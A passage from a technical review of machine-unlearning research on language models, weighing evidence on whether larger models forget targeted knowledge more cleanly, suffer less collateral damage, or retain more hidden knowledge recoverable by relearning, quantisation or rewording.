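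Later work also suggests that parameter count is not the main cause. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) describes the evidence on size and forgetting as mixed, and identifies feature learning (how much training changes a network's internal representations) as a key factor. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) studied small picture-drawing networks that people had bred on the website Picbreeder. These networks forgot less than conventionally trained ones, even when the conventional networks had the same architecture or fewer parameters. How a network organises its knowledge can therefore matter independently of its size.

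Ramasesh and colleagues tested language models for forgetting but not for overlap. They fine-tuned models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters on film reviews and then on Wikipedia, and the larger models performed better on the two combined.

The closest measurement of overlap in language models comes from research on knowledge editing, which rewrites individual facts by calculating a weight change directly. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out how much an edit to one fact disturbs another. If $k_e$ and $k_j$ are the vectors that a layer uses to look up the edited fact and the other fact, the disturbance is proportional to

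$$p(k_e,k_j) = \frac{k_e^T C^{-1} k_j}{k_e^T C^{-1} k_e}$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of all such vectors. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ discounts directions that many facts have in common. Without it, and with vectors of equal length, this would be the cosine from the linear-layer example.

Hu and colleagues calculated $p$ for every pair among 128 facts. Within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, the values tended to cluster more tightly around zero in larger models. Hu and colleagues measured this clustering with kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most values are close to the average and a few are far from it. Kurtosis does not measure the average overlap. It also varied between families, and was lower in the Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, than in much smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models.

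It is also doubtful whether the result applies to unlearning. In a linear layer, plain gradient descent changes the weights along $x$, without multiplying it by $C^{-1}$, so the damage depends on the overlap between raw activations. Hu and colleagues found no tendency towards orthogonality in the raw activations of two 8-billion-parameter Llama models.

Some related facts overlapped heavily at every model size compared. In the first layer of four models, from GPT-2 Small to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had a $p$ value above 0.95, reaching 1.00 in GPT-J. If an edit in that layer changes Mayakovsky's native language to French, Bukovsky's changes to French too. Such pairs matter more for unlearning than the average pair, because the knowledge most at risk of being lost by accident is usually closely related to the target. A model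 could have very low overlap between virology and football and still be unable to forget dangerous virology without losing vaccine research.

Nobody appears to have directly measured how the entanglement between the knowledge to be forgotten and the knowledge to be retained changes with the size of a language model. Existing evidence makes it plausible that entanglement decreases with size when the two cover unrelated subjects, but there is little evidence on whether it does so for closely related subjects.

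### Whether disentangled models unlearn with less damage

Testing this requires models that differ in entanglement but have the same size and training data. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) built such models using selective gradient masking, a training method Shilov and colleagues had developed for a different purpose.

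Selective gradient masking reserves a small part of the network for one subject while the model is still learning. Here the subject was biology, which made up 3.7% of the training text, and the reserved part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each block of the network. Training then depended on the text:

- **Biology articles** updated only the reserved weights. The method set the gradients for all other weights to zero.
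- **A random 10% of the other articles** passed through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.
- **The remaining articles** updated all the weights in the normal way.

Shilov and colleagues deleted the reserved weights after training, which removed most of the biology knowledge. Wybitul and colleagues kept the weights and used the masking only to make biology knowledge more separate from the rest. They trained six models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, applying the masking to the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training steps. They then used three statistical measures to test how well each model's final-layer activations separated biology from other text. Separation increased with more masking on all three measures, and the largest jump came between 40% and 60%.

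They then unlearned biology from every model with three methods: RMU, weighted gradient ascent and weight divergence regularisation. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology text, concentrating on tokens the model predicts confidently, while continuing to train on retained text. Weight divergence regularisation trains on retained text while pushing all weights away from their original values. They tried four to six settings of each method, with five random seeds per setting, without giving the algorithms any information about which weights had been reserved. They compared the retain cost at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

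| Method | Retain cost in the most disentangled models | Cost to neighbouring subjects such as medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower than without masking | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping error bars | Lower, with overlapping error bars |
| RMU | About 4 times lower, though the model with 20% masking did equally well | No clear pattern |

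This is good evidence that a model's internal organisation affects how much damage unlearning does. Earlier studies varied the data or the algorithm, either of which could have changed the result for other reasons. The weighted gradient ascent result is especially useful because the algorithm spared the neighbouring subjects of medicine and chemistry, even though it was given no text from either to protect.

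Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot completely isolate entanglement. Masking also concentrates biology in a few weights, so some of the benefit could come from where the knowledge is, rather than from how little it shares with the rest. Masking probably also leaves the model with less biology knowledge. When Shilov and colleagues masked throughout training, the model was only as good at biology, before any deletion, as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. A 0.4 rise in loss may therefore mean something different in a heavily masked model, which had less knowledge to remove. Measuring each model against its own starting point only partly solves this problem.

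The fourfold figure also doesn't measure an effect of size, because all six models were the same size. Masking is a strong intervention designed to separate one subject from the others, and we don't know whether growing a model from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters changes entanglement nearly as much.

### Separation that training imposes

Shilov and colleagues did compare sizes. They trained models with 8 to 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. To imitate imperfect labelling, they left some of the Spanish unlabelled, so that it could update any weight. They then asked how much Spanish had leaked into the weights that remained after deletion:

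$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss on Spanish}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens seen in training}}$$

In one run, a model's training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. Larger models leaked less than smaller ones at every proportion of unlabelled Spanish.

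The method seems to work partly because the separation reinforces itself. Once the reserved weights have specialised in Spanish, even unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those weights. Shilov and colleagues found that when the text was Spanish, the gradients were much larger relative to the weights in the reserved part.

The trend is encouraging, but factors other than model size could also explain it. Training data grew with the models, so the largest trained for about eight times as many steps as the smallest and had more time to develop the separation. The number of reserved hidden units stayed at 64, so their share of each layer's hidden units fell from 12.5% in the smallest model to about 3% in the largest. Even the largest model, with 64 million parameters, is tiny by current standards.

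Selective gradient masking also did well on the relearning test in the 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an ordinary model, compared with 13 million after RMU. The most strictly filtered model needed just as many as the masked model, so by this measure the method came close to removal. Compared with filtered models of similar general ability, however, the masked model regained some of the lost biology faster at first, which suggests that part of it was removed less thoroughly than the rest.

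But this is only indirect evidence about gradient-based unlearning. With masking, the developer chooses where knowledge will go before the model learns it, and afterwards knows exactly which weights to delete. Someone unlearning a finished model has neither advantage. The leakage trend suggests that larger models follow an imposed division more closely, but it doesn't show that they would form one without masking, or that gradient ascent or NPO could find the boundary if one existed. The results may be a better argument for planning removal during pretraining than for expecting removal after training to get easier as models grow.

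### Whether less damage means more removal

Even if larger models were more disentangled and suffered less damage, unlearning could still suppress the target knowledge without removing it. Measuring damage to other knowledge does not test whether the target is gone. An edit can be very precise because it only blocks access to the target, leaving both the stored target knowledge and everything else intact.

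Suppose a model stores 1,000 facts about viruses. The score of each answer is $s_i = g\,a_i$, where $a_i$ is the stored association for that fact and $g$ is a shared signal that equals 1 on virology text and 0 on everything else. If every $a_i$ is 5, unlearning can reduce all 1,000 scores to 0.5 by cutting $g$ to 0.1. Performance on other subjects doesn't change, because $g$ is already 0 there. But the associations are all still stored, so fine-tuning on ten of the facts could restore $g$ to 1 and bring back the other 990 answers. A model trained on data filtered to exclude these facts would learn only the ten it was given and whatever it could infer from them.

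In this example, disentanglement makes suppression easier because the shortcut depends on the model having a separate signal for virology. If virology and medicine shared a signal, cutting it would damage medicine, and training on retained text would counteract the cut. Unlearning might then have to change the associations themselves. Real networks are more complicated, but we would expect a block of this kind to allow what happened in the TOFU experiment where a forgotten book title returned without appearing in the new training data.

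Suppression can leave the knowledge a model is meant to keep almost unaffected. When Lee and colleagues flattened their bilingual model's predictions on Korean, the loss on Korean rose in one run from 3.47 to 11.33, while the loss on English rose only from 4.936 to 4.944. Yet models unlearned in this way regained the forgotten skill much faster than copies distilled from them into fresh weights.

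RMU shows the same mismatch across two papers. In the experiment by Wybitul and colleagues, it affected retained text about a hundredth as much as weight divergence regularisation did. In the experiment by Shilov and colleagues, on a model of the same size trained on the same kind of data, its unlearning wore off early in fine-tuning. The two papers used different settings for RMU, so the comparison is rough, but it is hard to treat a small effect on retained text as a sign of removal when one of the least damaging methods is so easy to undo. Weight divergence regularisation, which was designed to make unlearning resist tampering, benefited least from disentanglement. Methods that change the weights a lot may damage retained knowledge no matter how well the model separates its subjects.

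A better version of the argument is that larger models let developers take unlearning further. Developers normally stop when the damage to retained knowledge becomes unacceptable. If each step does less damage in a larger model, they can take more steps, edit more layers or use a harsher method before reaching that limit. The TOFU experiment gives this some support, because fine-tuning recovered fewer of the missing keywords when unlearning had gone further.

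How much the reduced damage helps depends on what was limiting the unlearning. NPO and SimNPO updates shrink once the forget text is unlikely, so extra steps achieve little, however much damage a developer will accept. RMU already does so little damage that cutting it to a quarter hardly changes how much unlearning a developer can do. The reduction matters most for methods that could erase more knowledge if they did less damage, but the evidence is thinnest for these methods.

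Low overlap also limits how far unlearning spreads, which this argument usually leaves out. A forget set never contains every fact or phrasing that should be removed, so unlearning has to spread from the listed examples to the unlisted ones. In the linear layer, $-D\cos(x,x')$ governs this spread as well as the damage to retained facts. If a larger model stores all its facts more separately, an edit will harm fewer retained facts, but it will also reach fewer of the target facts missing from the forget set. Cleaner removal requires low overlap between forget and retain knowledge and high overlap within the forget domain. Studies of model size have measured something close to average overlap across all facts, which is not enough to determine whether larger models have this combination.

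Some evidence suggests that connections between facts in the forget domain make them easier to unlearn. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, trained four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters to unlearn Harry Potter and facts about US senators. They scored each prompt by how closely the people and things it named were connected in the source text. Before unlearning, the models answered well-connected prompts correctly more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting on retained text, the correlations were negative, between −0.14 and −0.25. They attribute this to well-connected facts sharing weights with many other facts in the forget set, so that gradient ascent affects them repeatedly.

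With a gentler method, which trains the model to give generic answers, the correlation stayed positive at 0.16 to 0.33, so connections helped forgetting under one method and hindered it under the other. These scores measure connections in the source text, not inside the network, and Shah and colleagues tested recall rather than relearning. They also found no consistent effect of size. They reworded questions to appeal to authority, to see whether forgotten answers would return, and compared the relative gain across the four models. For Harry Potter, larger models recovered less under both methods. For senators, larger models recovered more under the gentler method, with almost no trend under gradient ascent. With only four models from different families, none of these trends is reliable.

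A relearning test on the six models of Wybitul and colleagues would be a much more direct check. If the disentangled models took longer to relearn biology, relative to filtered models, at the same loss of performance on retained data, then disentanglement would have helped remove some of the knowledge. If they relearned it just as quickly, disentanglement would only have protected the rest of the model.

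## The view that size mainly protects retained abilities

A third view is that larger and smaller models forget the target knowledge to about the same degree, but larger models keep more of their other knowledge and abilities. This is a weaker claim than the view that unlearning removes knowledge more cleanly from larger models, because it doesn't require them to lose more of the stored knowledge. If it is right, developers could measure forgetting on a small model and expect a similar result, with less damage, on a large one.

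### A scaling study on invented authors

The main support comes from Di Gennaro and colleagues, who wrote in 2026 that they knew of no systematic study of how size affects unlearning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on TOFU, then made each model forget part of the data using either SimNPO or their own method, margin self-correction (MASC).

MASC compares the next token of a forget answer with the model's favourite alternatives. If $z(v)$ is the logit of token $v$, $y_t$ the original token at position $t$, and $S$ the set of the $k$ most likely alternatives, the margin is

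$$m_t = \beta z(y_t) - \log\sum_{v\in S} e^{\beta z(v)}$$

Training lowers this margin only where it is too large, and it penalises drift from the original model's predictions on retained data. In the main TOFU experiment, $k$ was 10 and $\beta$ was 1. Training stopped once, in a small sample, the proportion of positions where the original token held more than 70% of the probability it shared with the alternatives had fallen to 47.5% or less.

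They measured recall with ROUGE, which scores the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the correct one. They tested verbatim recall with the original TOFU questions and paraphrased recall with reworded ones. For each measure, they averaged the scores over random seeds and fitted a power law, $s(N) = CN^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. If $\alpha$ is zero, the score does not depend on model size.

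| Measure | Exponent before unlearning | After SimNPO | After MASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall of forget answers | 0.269 | −0.004 | 0.018 |
| Paraphrased recall of forget answers | 0.111 | 0.019 | −0.041 |
| Utility on retained data | Not reported | 0.149 | 0.157 |

The largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest. The fitted curves imply that, before unlearning, verbatim recall doubled over that range and paraphrased recall rose by about a third. After unlearning, both barely changed with model size. Utility rose from about 0.42 to 0.62 with SimNPO and from about 0.40 to 0.60 with MASC.

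The fits for forgetting have low $R^2$ values, from 0.34 to 0.45, as we would expect if size made little difference. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the trend accounts for, and a flat trend can't account for much. Combined with the exponents, these values imply that scores varied across the four sizes with a standard deviation of only about 1 to 7%. The trend in utility is much clearer, with $R^2$ values above 0.96, although four sizes from one family are a small sample.

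### Whether equal scores mean equal forgetting

Models of different sizes would score differently even if they had never seen the answers, so similar scores after unlearning don't necessarily mean that the models forgot equally well. Di Gennaro and colleagues also tested the Qwen models before fine-tuning them on TOFU. The two smaller models scored about 0.20 on verbatim recall, the 3-billion-parameter model 0.38 and the 7-billion-parameter model 0.43.

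After unlearning, the fitted scores were about 0.38 to 0.41 at every model size. For the largest model, this was slightly below its score before training on the invented authors. For the smallest, it was still nearly twice the score before that training. On this comparison, forgetting was more complete in the larger models.

But the comparison is unfair to the small models, which had not yet learned the style of TOFU answers. A better reference is a model fine-tuned only on the retained authors. The paper includes one for Llama 2 7B, which scored about 0.40 on the forget questions without having seen the answers, probably by repeating words from the question and copying the usual form of an answer. A score near 0.4 may therefore be close to the floor for any model that has learned to write TOFU answers. If so, the flat trend is weak evidence about differences in how much knowledge remains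 in the models. Testing this would require a retain-only reference for each Qwen size.

MASC's stopping rule may also explain some of the similarity, because it ends training when a model meets a set standard of forgetting. If models of every size train until they meet the same standard, they will show similar forgetting partly because of the rule. SimNPO has no such rule, so its similar results across sizes are more informative.

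*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a combined unlearning score for SimNPO on TOFU of 0.681, 0.688 and 0.752 for Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The higher score at 8 billion parameters fits the view that size helps, but this comparison is less tidy because forgetting varied across the three models. The 3-billion-parameter model was much less thoroughly unlearned than the other two, as measured by how detectable the forget data remained.

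### Whether larger models pay a lower retain cost

The utility result has a similar problem. Di Gennaro and colleagues report only the utility that remained after unlearning, not how much each model lost. The larger models probably started with higher utility, because they recalled the forgotten authors better before unlearning and had learned the retained authors in the same fine-tuning. If so, they would still have had higher utility after unlearning even if every model had lost the same share.

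*Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* does include starting scores for the LLaVA-1.5 models it compares. The researchers tested the models on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, before and after applying five unlearning methods. The 7-billion-parameter model lost between 0.6 and 2.6 points, and the 13-billion-parameter model lost between 0.3 and 0.7. With NPO, the smaller model lost 2.6 points and the larger one lost 0.3. The paper attributes this protection to a "more resilient internal representation" in the larger model, and uses redundancy to explain why unlearning was harder in that model.

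The larger model may have suffered less damage because it forgot less. Both models trained for five epochs at the same learning rate, and under all five methods the larger one answered more of the single-step questions it was supposed to forget. Before unlearning, the 7-billion-parameter model answered about 92% of all questions about the invented people exactly, and the 13-billion-parameter model about 96%. If we use these figures as the starting points for both forgotten and retained people, then under NPO the smaller model lost about 0.59 points of accuracy on retained people for every point it lost on forgotten people, and the larger model lost about 0.55. Under gradient difference, the larger model did slightly worse, at 0.33 against 0.27. By this rough measure, size hardly improved the trade-off for knowledge about people, though it may still have protected general image understanding.

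Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, found no consistent benefit from size either. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on information about 60 invented people, then had the models unlearn five of them. Before unlearning, all three models correctly answered 98.6% of the direct questions about those five and 100% of those about the others, so differences in starting scores can't explain the results on these questions. The table gives accuracy after unlearning, first on the forgotten people and then on the retained ones.

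| Method | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 44.8 / 73.3 | 80.0 / 88.7 | 77.6 / 82.0 |
| NPO | 85.2 / 97.0 | 97.1 / 100.0 | 97.1 / 100.0 |
| MMUnlearner, language weights only | 40.0 / 79.5 | 44.8 / 93.7 | 14.3 / 64.0 |

With NPO, the larger models kept nearly everything they were meant to keep but forgot almost nothing. With MMUnlearner, which updates only the weights most relevant to the target, the largest model forgot the most and retained the least. With gradient difference, the gap between retained and forgotten accuracy shrank from 28 points in the smallest model to 4 in the largest. With none of these methods did forgetting stay steady while damage to retained abilities fell as model size increased.

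The best evidence that larger models lose less of their retained abilities is older and comes from unlearning text that the models learned in pretraining. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, applied gradient ascent to GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters to make each one forget 32 passages of 200 tokens from its pretraining data. They stopped when the model could reproduce the passages no better than text it had never seen, using a threshold calculated separately for each size.

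| Model size | Average accuracy on nine language tasks | Average score on four dialogue tasks | Epochs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 | 17.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 | 10.8 |

The smallest model lost almost three quarters of its dialogue score, while the largest lost about 3%. The larger models also needed fewer epochs to unlearn the target text, even though they had memorised more of it at the start. Jang and colleagues concluded that larger language models are "strong unlearners".

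Every model in this comparison had to reach a similar level of forgetting before its loss of retained abilities was measured, which avoids the main weakness of the LLaVA experiment. This stopping rule also means the comparison can't show that size leaves forgetting unchanged. Performance still dropped substantially at every size when the models had to forget 128 passages at once. Splitting the passages into four groups of 32 and unlearning one group at a time avoided nearly all of the damage.

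Jang and colleagues' result is what we would expect if larger models are less entangled, but they didn't measure entanglement. They also tested only whether the models could reproduce the passages, and didn't fine-tune the models afterwards to see how quickly the text returned.

### The claim of scale-independent erasure

Few researchers have compared models much larger than these, partly because unlearning needs a lot of memory. With eight Nvidia H200 processors, *UCD* (2025) could run existing methods on Llama 2 13B, but NPO ran out of memory on the 70-billion-parameter version.

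In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 14 billion parameters by rounding the models' weights to four bits. They claim "scale-independent true erasure" for Llama and Mistral, which they call standard models. If this were right, it would support a stronger version of the third view, in which size doesn't affect removal itself.

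The method looks for a direction in the model's activations that marks a particular person or band, then blocks it. When the block triggers, the method records the model's refusal and its original factual answer. It then trains a small add-on to the weights to favor the refusals over the factual answers, so the block is no longer needed. The experiment covered 11 musicians and bands.

The claim of erasure rests on how often the model mentions the target's name and on EL10, which summarises how much probability the model gives the name early in its answer. Mahmood and colleagues call the result "true erasure" when the model mentions the name in at most 5% of answers and EL10 is below 1, and "obfuscation" when mentions are rare but EL10 is above 1.

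Both measurements cover only the name, not the facts associated with it. A model could avoid saying "Taylor Swift" and still store her date of birth, songs and awards. The training loss also directly penalises the probability of name tokens, so low scores may show only that this penalty worked. When Mahmood and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without the penalty, name mentions rose from 0 to 3.3% and EL10 from 0.066 to 0.275.

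Their own results also give little support to the idea that removal is equally complete at every size. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model had an EL10 of 3.06, which they classify as obfuscation, while the 8-billion-parameter one qualified as true erasure. Only Mistral qualified at both sizes tested, 3 and 7 billion. The 14-billion-parameter model was Qwen, which they place in a separate "reasoning" group where the outcome did depend on size. They ran each model once and did not test whether later fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back.

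### What overlap scores miss

The scaling study by Di Gennaro and colleagues used a better measure of recall, but overlap with a correct answer still can't show whether knowledge was suppressed or removed, as their own quantisation test illustrates. They used SimNPO to make a 7-billion-parameter model forget text from the Harry Potter books, and its score for verbatim memorisation fell from 99.7 to zero. Rounding the unlearned model's weights to four bits raised the score to 71.3, without any new training on the books. A model retrained without the target text scored about 14 both before and after rounding.

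MASC held up much better, scoring about 0.9 both before and after rounding. On a set of news articles, its score rose from 1.1 to 5.8, while SimNPO's rose from 8.0 to 37.6. This makes MASC harder to reverse by rounding, but rounding isn't a relearning test.

Di Gennaro and colleagues ran the rounding test only on models with about 7 billion parameters. At that size, the two methods differed greatly in how easily the text came back, even though their trends in the size comparison were similarly flat. Models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters could likewise have similar overlap scores but store different amounts of knowledge. Paraphrased questions test recall a little better, but a model can fail those too and still reveal the knowledge in another format, as in the biography experiments by Krishnan and colleagues.

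Measurements inside the network could be a better test, but they need adjusting for size as well. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) proposes copying the internal states of an unlearned model into the original model, then measuring how much this disrupts the forgotten answer. As a check, the researchers applied the measure to Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned on only part of TOFU. Scores fell slightly with size even though none of these models had undergone unlearning. The paper attributes this to leaving out a little training data, which changes the internal states of a larger model less. A lower score in a large unlearned model therefore doesn't by itself show that unlearning was shallower.

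### Knowledge from fine-tuning and from pretraining

Most of these size comparisons use facts about invented people, which the models learned in a brief round of fine-tuning. The knowledge that developers want to remove from commercial models usually comes from pretraining, and it may respond differently to unlearning.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared how unlearning affects fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on real faces and landmarks paired with invented identities, then applied NPO with the same settings to both kinds of knowledge. Performance on the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first epoch, while performance on the pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly.

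They also offer a theoretical reason to expect different retain costs. If fine-tuning added the target knowledge, returning to the weights from before fine-tuning removes it at no cost to what the model already knew. For pretrained knowledge there is no earlier version to return to, and under their assumptions

$$\text{retain cost} \;\ge\; \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K} \;>\; 0$$

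where $\gamma$ is how far the model's score on the target has to fall, and $\mu$, $K$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are constants. The bound has the form we would get if each unit of weight change could lower the target score by at most $K$. Forgetting would then require a change of at least $\gamma/K$, and the damage to other knowledge would grow roughly with the square of that distance. For a given amount of forgetting, the lower bound would shrink in larger models only if they had a larger $K$, a smaller $\mu$ or a larger $\varepsilon_0$, and the result doesn't establish any of these.

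The part of the argument about unlearning without any loss of retained abilities applies only loosely to TOFU. The model learns the retained authors in the same fine-tuning as the forgotten ones, so returning to the earlier weights would erase both. But the argument suggests why TOFU may be easier than the real task, since unlearning mostly has to reverse a recent and fairly small change.

Two earlier experiments also found that fine-tuned knowledge is more fragile than pretrained knowledge. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) compared invented people with real celebrities in Llama 2 7B, using the same number of questions for each person, and found the invented people easier to unlearn. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) applied a relearning test to random birthdays learned through fine-tuning. Relearning recovered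 less than 35% of the lost information after gradient difference, but much more after RMU. The researchers suspected that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, but they tested only one such dataset.

None of these experiments compared fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge across model sizes. The difference could be small at 0.5 billion parameters and large at 70 billion, or the reverse, so the flat forgetting trend in the Qwen2.5 models may not hold for pretrained knowledge. This problem affects the evidence on damage to retained abilities less, because Jang and colleagues used passages from pretraining. But the models had memorised those passages word for word, and forgetting a memorised passage is much easier than forgetting a subject learned from thousands of documents.

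## Whether more hidden knowledge survives in larger models

A model that has stopped answering questions about a fact may still produce it when prompted in another way. If larger models are more prone to suppression, they should retain more of this hidden knowledge, even when models of every size fail the original questions equally often. Testing this requires models that knew the facts equally well at the start and a second way of prompting them that was not used in the unlearning. The biography experiment by Krishnan and colleagues comes closest to meeting both conditions.

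### Lost answers, surviving biographies

They trained four GPT-2 models from scratch, with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters, on biographies of 10,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. Most of the values were drawn at random from long lists, so a model that had never read a person's biography could do little better than guess them.

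The models also trained on questions and answers about half of the people. The training data included no questions about the other half, so the models could answer such questions only from what they had learned from the biographies. By the end of training, they scored about 80% on these unseen questions and about 99% on completing biographies.

The people without training questions formed three groups of similar size. Two were targets for unlearning, and the models had been trained on one target group's biographies ten times as often as on the others, in varied wording. The third group was never a target, so it shows how much unlearning damaged other knowledge.

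Krishnan and colleagues then unlearned one kind of fact at a time, using only questions and answers, with no biographies in the forget set or the retain set. Afterwards they gave each model a newly worded biography that stopped just before the fact, and checked whether the model filled in the fact correctly.

With gradient ascent, models of every size lost the answers to the targeted questions, and larger models lost them at least as thoroughly as smaller ones. But the larger models could still complete more of the targeted biographies, and the gap between completing biographies and answering questions widened with size. The same happened with SimNPO. The results are averages over four kinds of fact and three random seeds, and each score is relative to the model's own score before unlearning. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that completely erasing information becomes harder as models grow.

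This is better evidence than most size comparisons offer. All the models were trained on the same data, so the larger ones had not been exposed to the facts more often. They also started with similar knowledge, and because the facts were random, a correct completion almost certainly came from the weights.

Strictly speaking, though, the surviving biographies show incomplete unlearning rather than suppression, because the models still output the facts when given the right kind of prompt. Including biographies in the forget set might have stopped those completions too.

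Krishnan and colleagues also tried refusal training, which teaches a model to answer "I don't know". The biography score never fell below 98% for either target group. They suggest that the models simply memorised the new reply, which had not appeared in pretraining. Because this method hid the answers almost perfectly and barely affected the biography score, model size could make little difference.

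### Whether damage or tuning explains the gap

Small models might complete fewer biographies because unlearning damaged them in general, rather than because it reached the targeted facts. Scores for untargeted people partly test this explanation. When Krishnan and colleagues trained the 20-million-parameter model to unlearn employers, its biography score for untargeted people fell by about 10% and its question score by about 25%.

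Biography scores fell more for targeted people than for untargeted people. The model kept about 20% more of its score for people who appeared ten times as often in its training data than for the less frequent target group. Even if the frequent group's score did not fall, the infrequent group's score must have fallen by about 20%, twice the drop for untargeted people. General damage can therefore explain at most about half of the infrequent group's drop.

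General damage from unlearning could still explain some of the difference between sizes. Suppose unlearning lowers a small model's scores by 10 points on every biography and a large model's by 2, and lowers both models' scores by a further 20 on the targeted biographies. The large model then loses 8 fewer points on the targeted biographies, even though unlearning removed the same amount of targeted knowledge from both. This is a realistic concern because Jang and colleagues found much less general damage in larger models. A fairer measure would subtract the loss on untargeted biographies from the loss on targeted ones at each size, but Krishnan and colleagues base their conclusion on the targeted scores alone.

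The settings are a bigger problem, because they differed by size:

| Model size | Learning rate | Weight on the retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 50 million | 0.0002 | 20 |
| 124 and 210 million | 0.00008 | 25 |

With an optimiser like Adam, the lower learning rate moves each weight about 40% as far per step. The heavier retain loss also keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. Both changes could leave more biographies intact in the larger models, regardless of any effect of size itself.

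The settings differed because Krishnan and colleagues tried several and chose what worked well for each model, and a rate that suits a small network can wreck a larger one. The difference is also roughly what we would expect from the argument about smaller edits. If a larger model needs less change to its weights before it fails the questions, a researcher who tunes for good results will choose a gentler setting, and more of the biographies will survive. A developer who tunes in the same way would get the same outcome, but we can't tell how much of it comes from size and how much from the settings.

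The most informative comparisons are between the 20 and 50 million parameter models and between the 124 and 210 million parameter models, because each pair shared settings. If the gap widens within both pairs, size is probably responsible. If most of the change comes between 50 and 124 million, where the settings changed, tuning is the more likely explanation.

### Facts the model read more often

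In the same experiment, biographies the model had read more often survived unlearning better at every model size, with both gradient ascent and SimNPO. The difference was large in the 20-million-parameter model, even though question scores fell below 20% for both target groups, which made them look equally forgotten.

Developers usually train larger models on more text, so if size and repetition both help hidden knowledge survive, comparing a small commercial model with a large one will combine the two effects.

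Krishnan and colleagues looked for the same effect of repetition in OLMo-7B, an open model whose pretraining text researchers can search. They used capital cities, book authors, and a mixture of facts from Wikipedia, and counted how often the two halves of each fact appeared close together. China and Beijing appeared together about 28 million times, and Aruba and Oranjestad about 44,000 times. For each dataset, they made the model unlearn either 100 common facts or 100 rare ones, using facts of medium frequency as the retain set.

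They then tested the model with reworded questions and by asking it to judge whether the correct answer was true or false. For a similar loss of general ability, scores on the reworded questions fell less for common facts than for rare ones. Where those scores fell for common facts, the true-or-false score stayed above 99%. The true-or-false score fell further for rare facts.

A model that tends to say "True" would do well on the second test without knowing anything, so the test would be better if it also included false answers. But this tendency should raise scores on rare and common facts alike, so it doesn't easily explain why rare facts scored lower.

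OLMo-7B is more than 30 times the size of the largest GPT-2 model in the first experiment, and its facts came from real pretraining data. The follow-up therefore strengthens the evidence that facts survive in other formats in models people actually use. It doesn't show that more facts survive as size increases, because it tested only one size.

### Popular and rare facts in Llama 3

Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *The Silence of the Facts*, varied size and frequency together. Their benchmark, UNLamb, has about 11,600 questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and ranks them by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on all the questions, then unlearned either the most popular or the least popular 10%.

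The table gives each model's ROUGE recall, from 0 to 1, first on the facts it was supposed to forget and then on the facts it was supposed to keep.

| Method | Popular, 1B | Popular, 3B | Popular, 8B | Rare, 1B | Rare, 3B | Rare, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.46 / 0.13 | 0.82 / 0.34 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.16 / 0.13 | 0.21 / 0.34 | 0.97 / 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.19 / 0.41 | 0.02 / 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.63 / 0.87 |
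| Gradient difference | 0.33 / 0.12 | 0.53 / 0.32 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.32 | 0.85 / 0.98 |
| NPO | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.54 / 0.13 | 0.41 / 0.83 | 0.07 / 0.09 | 0.05 / 0.23 | 0.76 / 0.94 |
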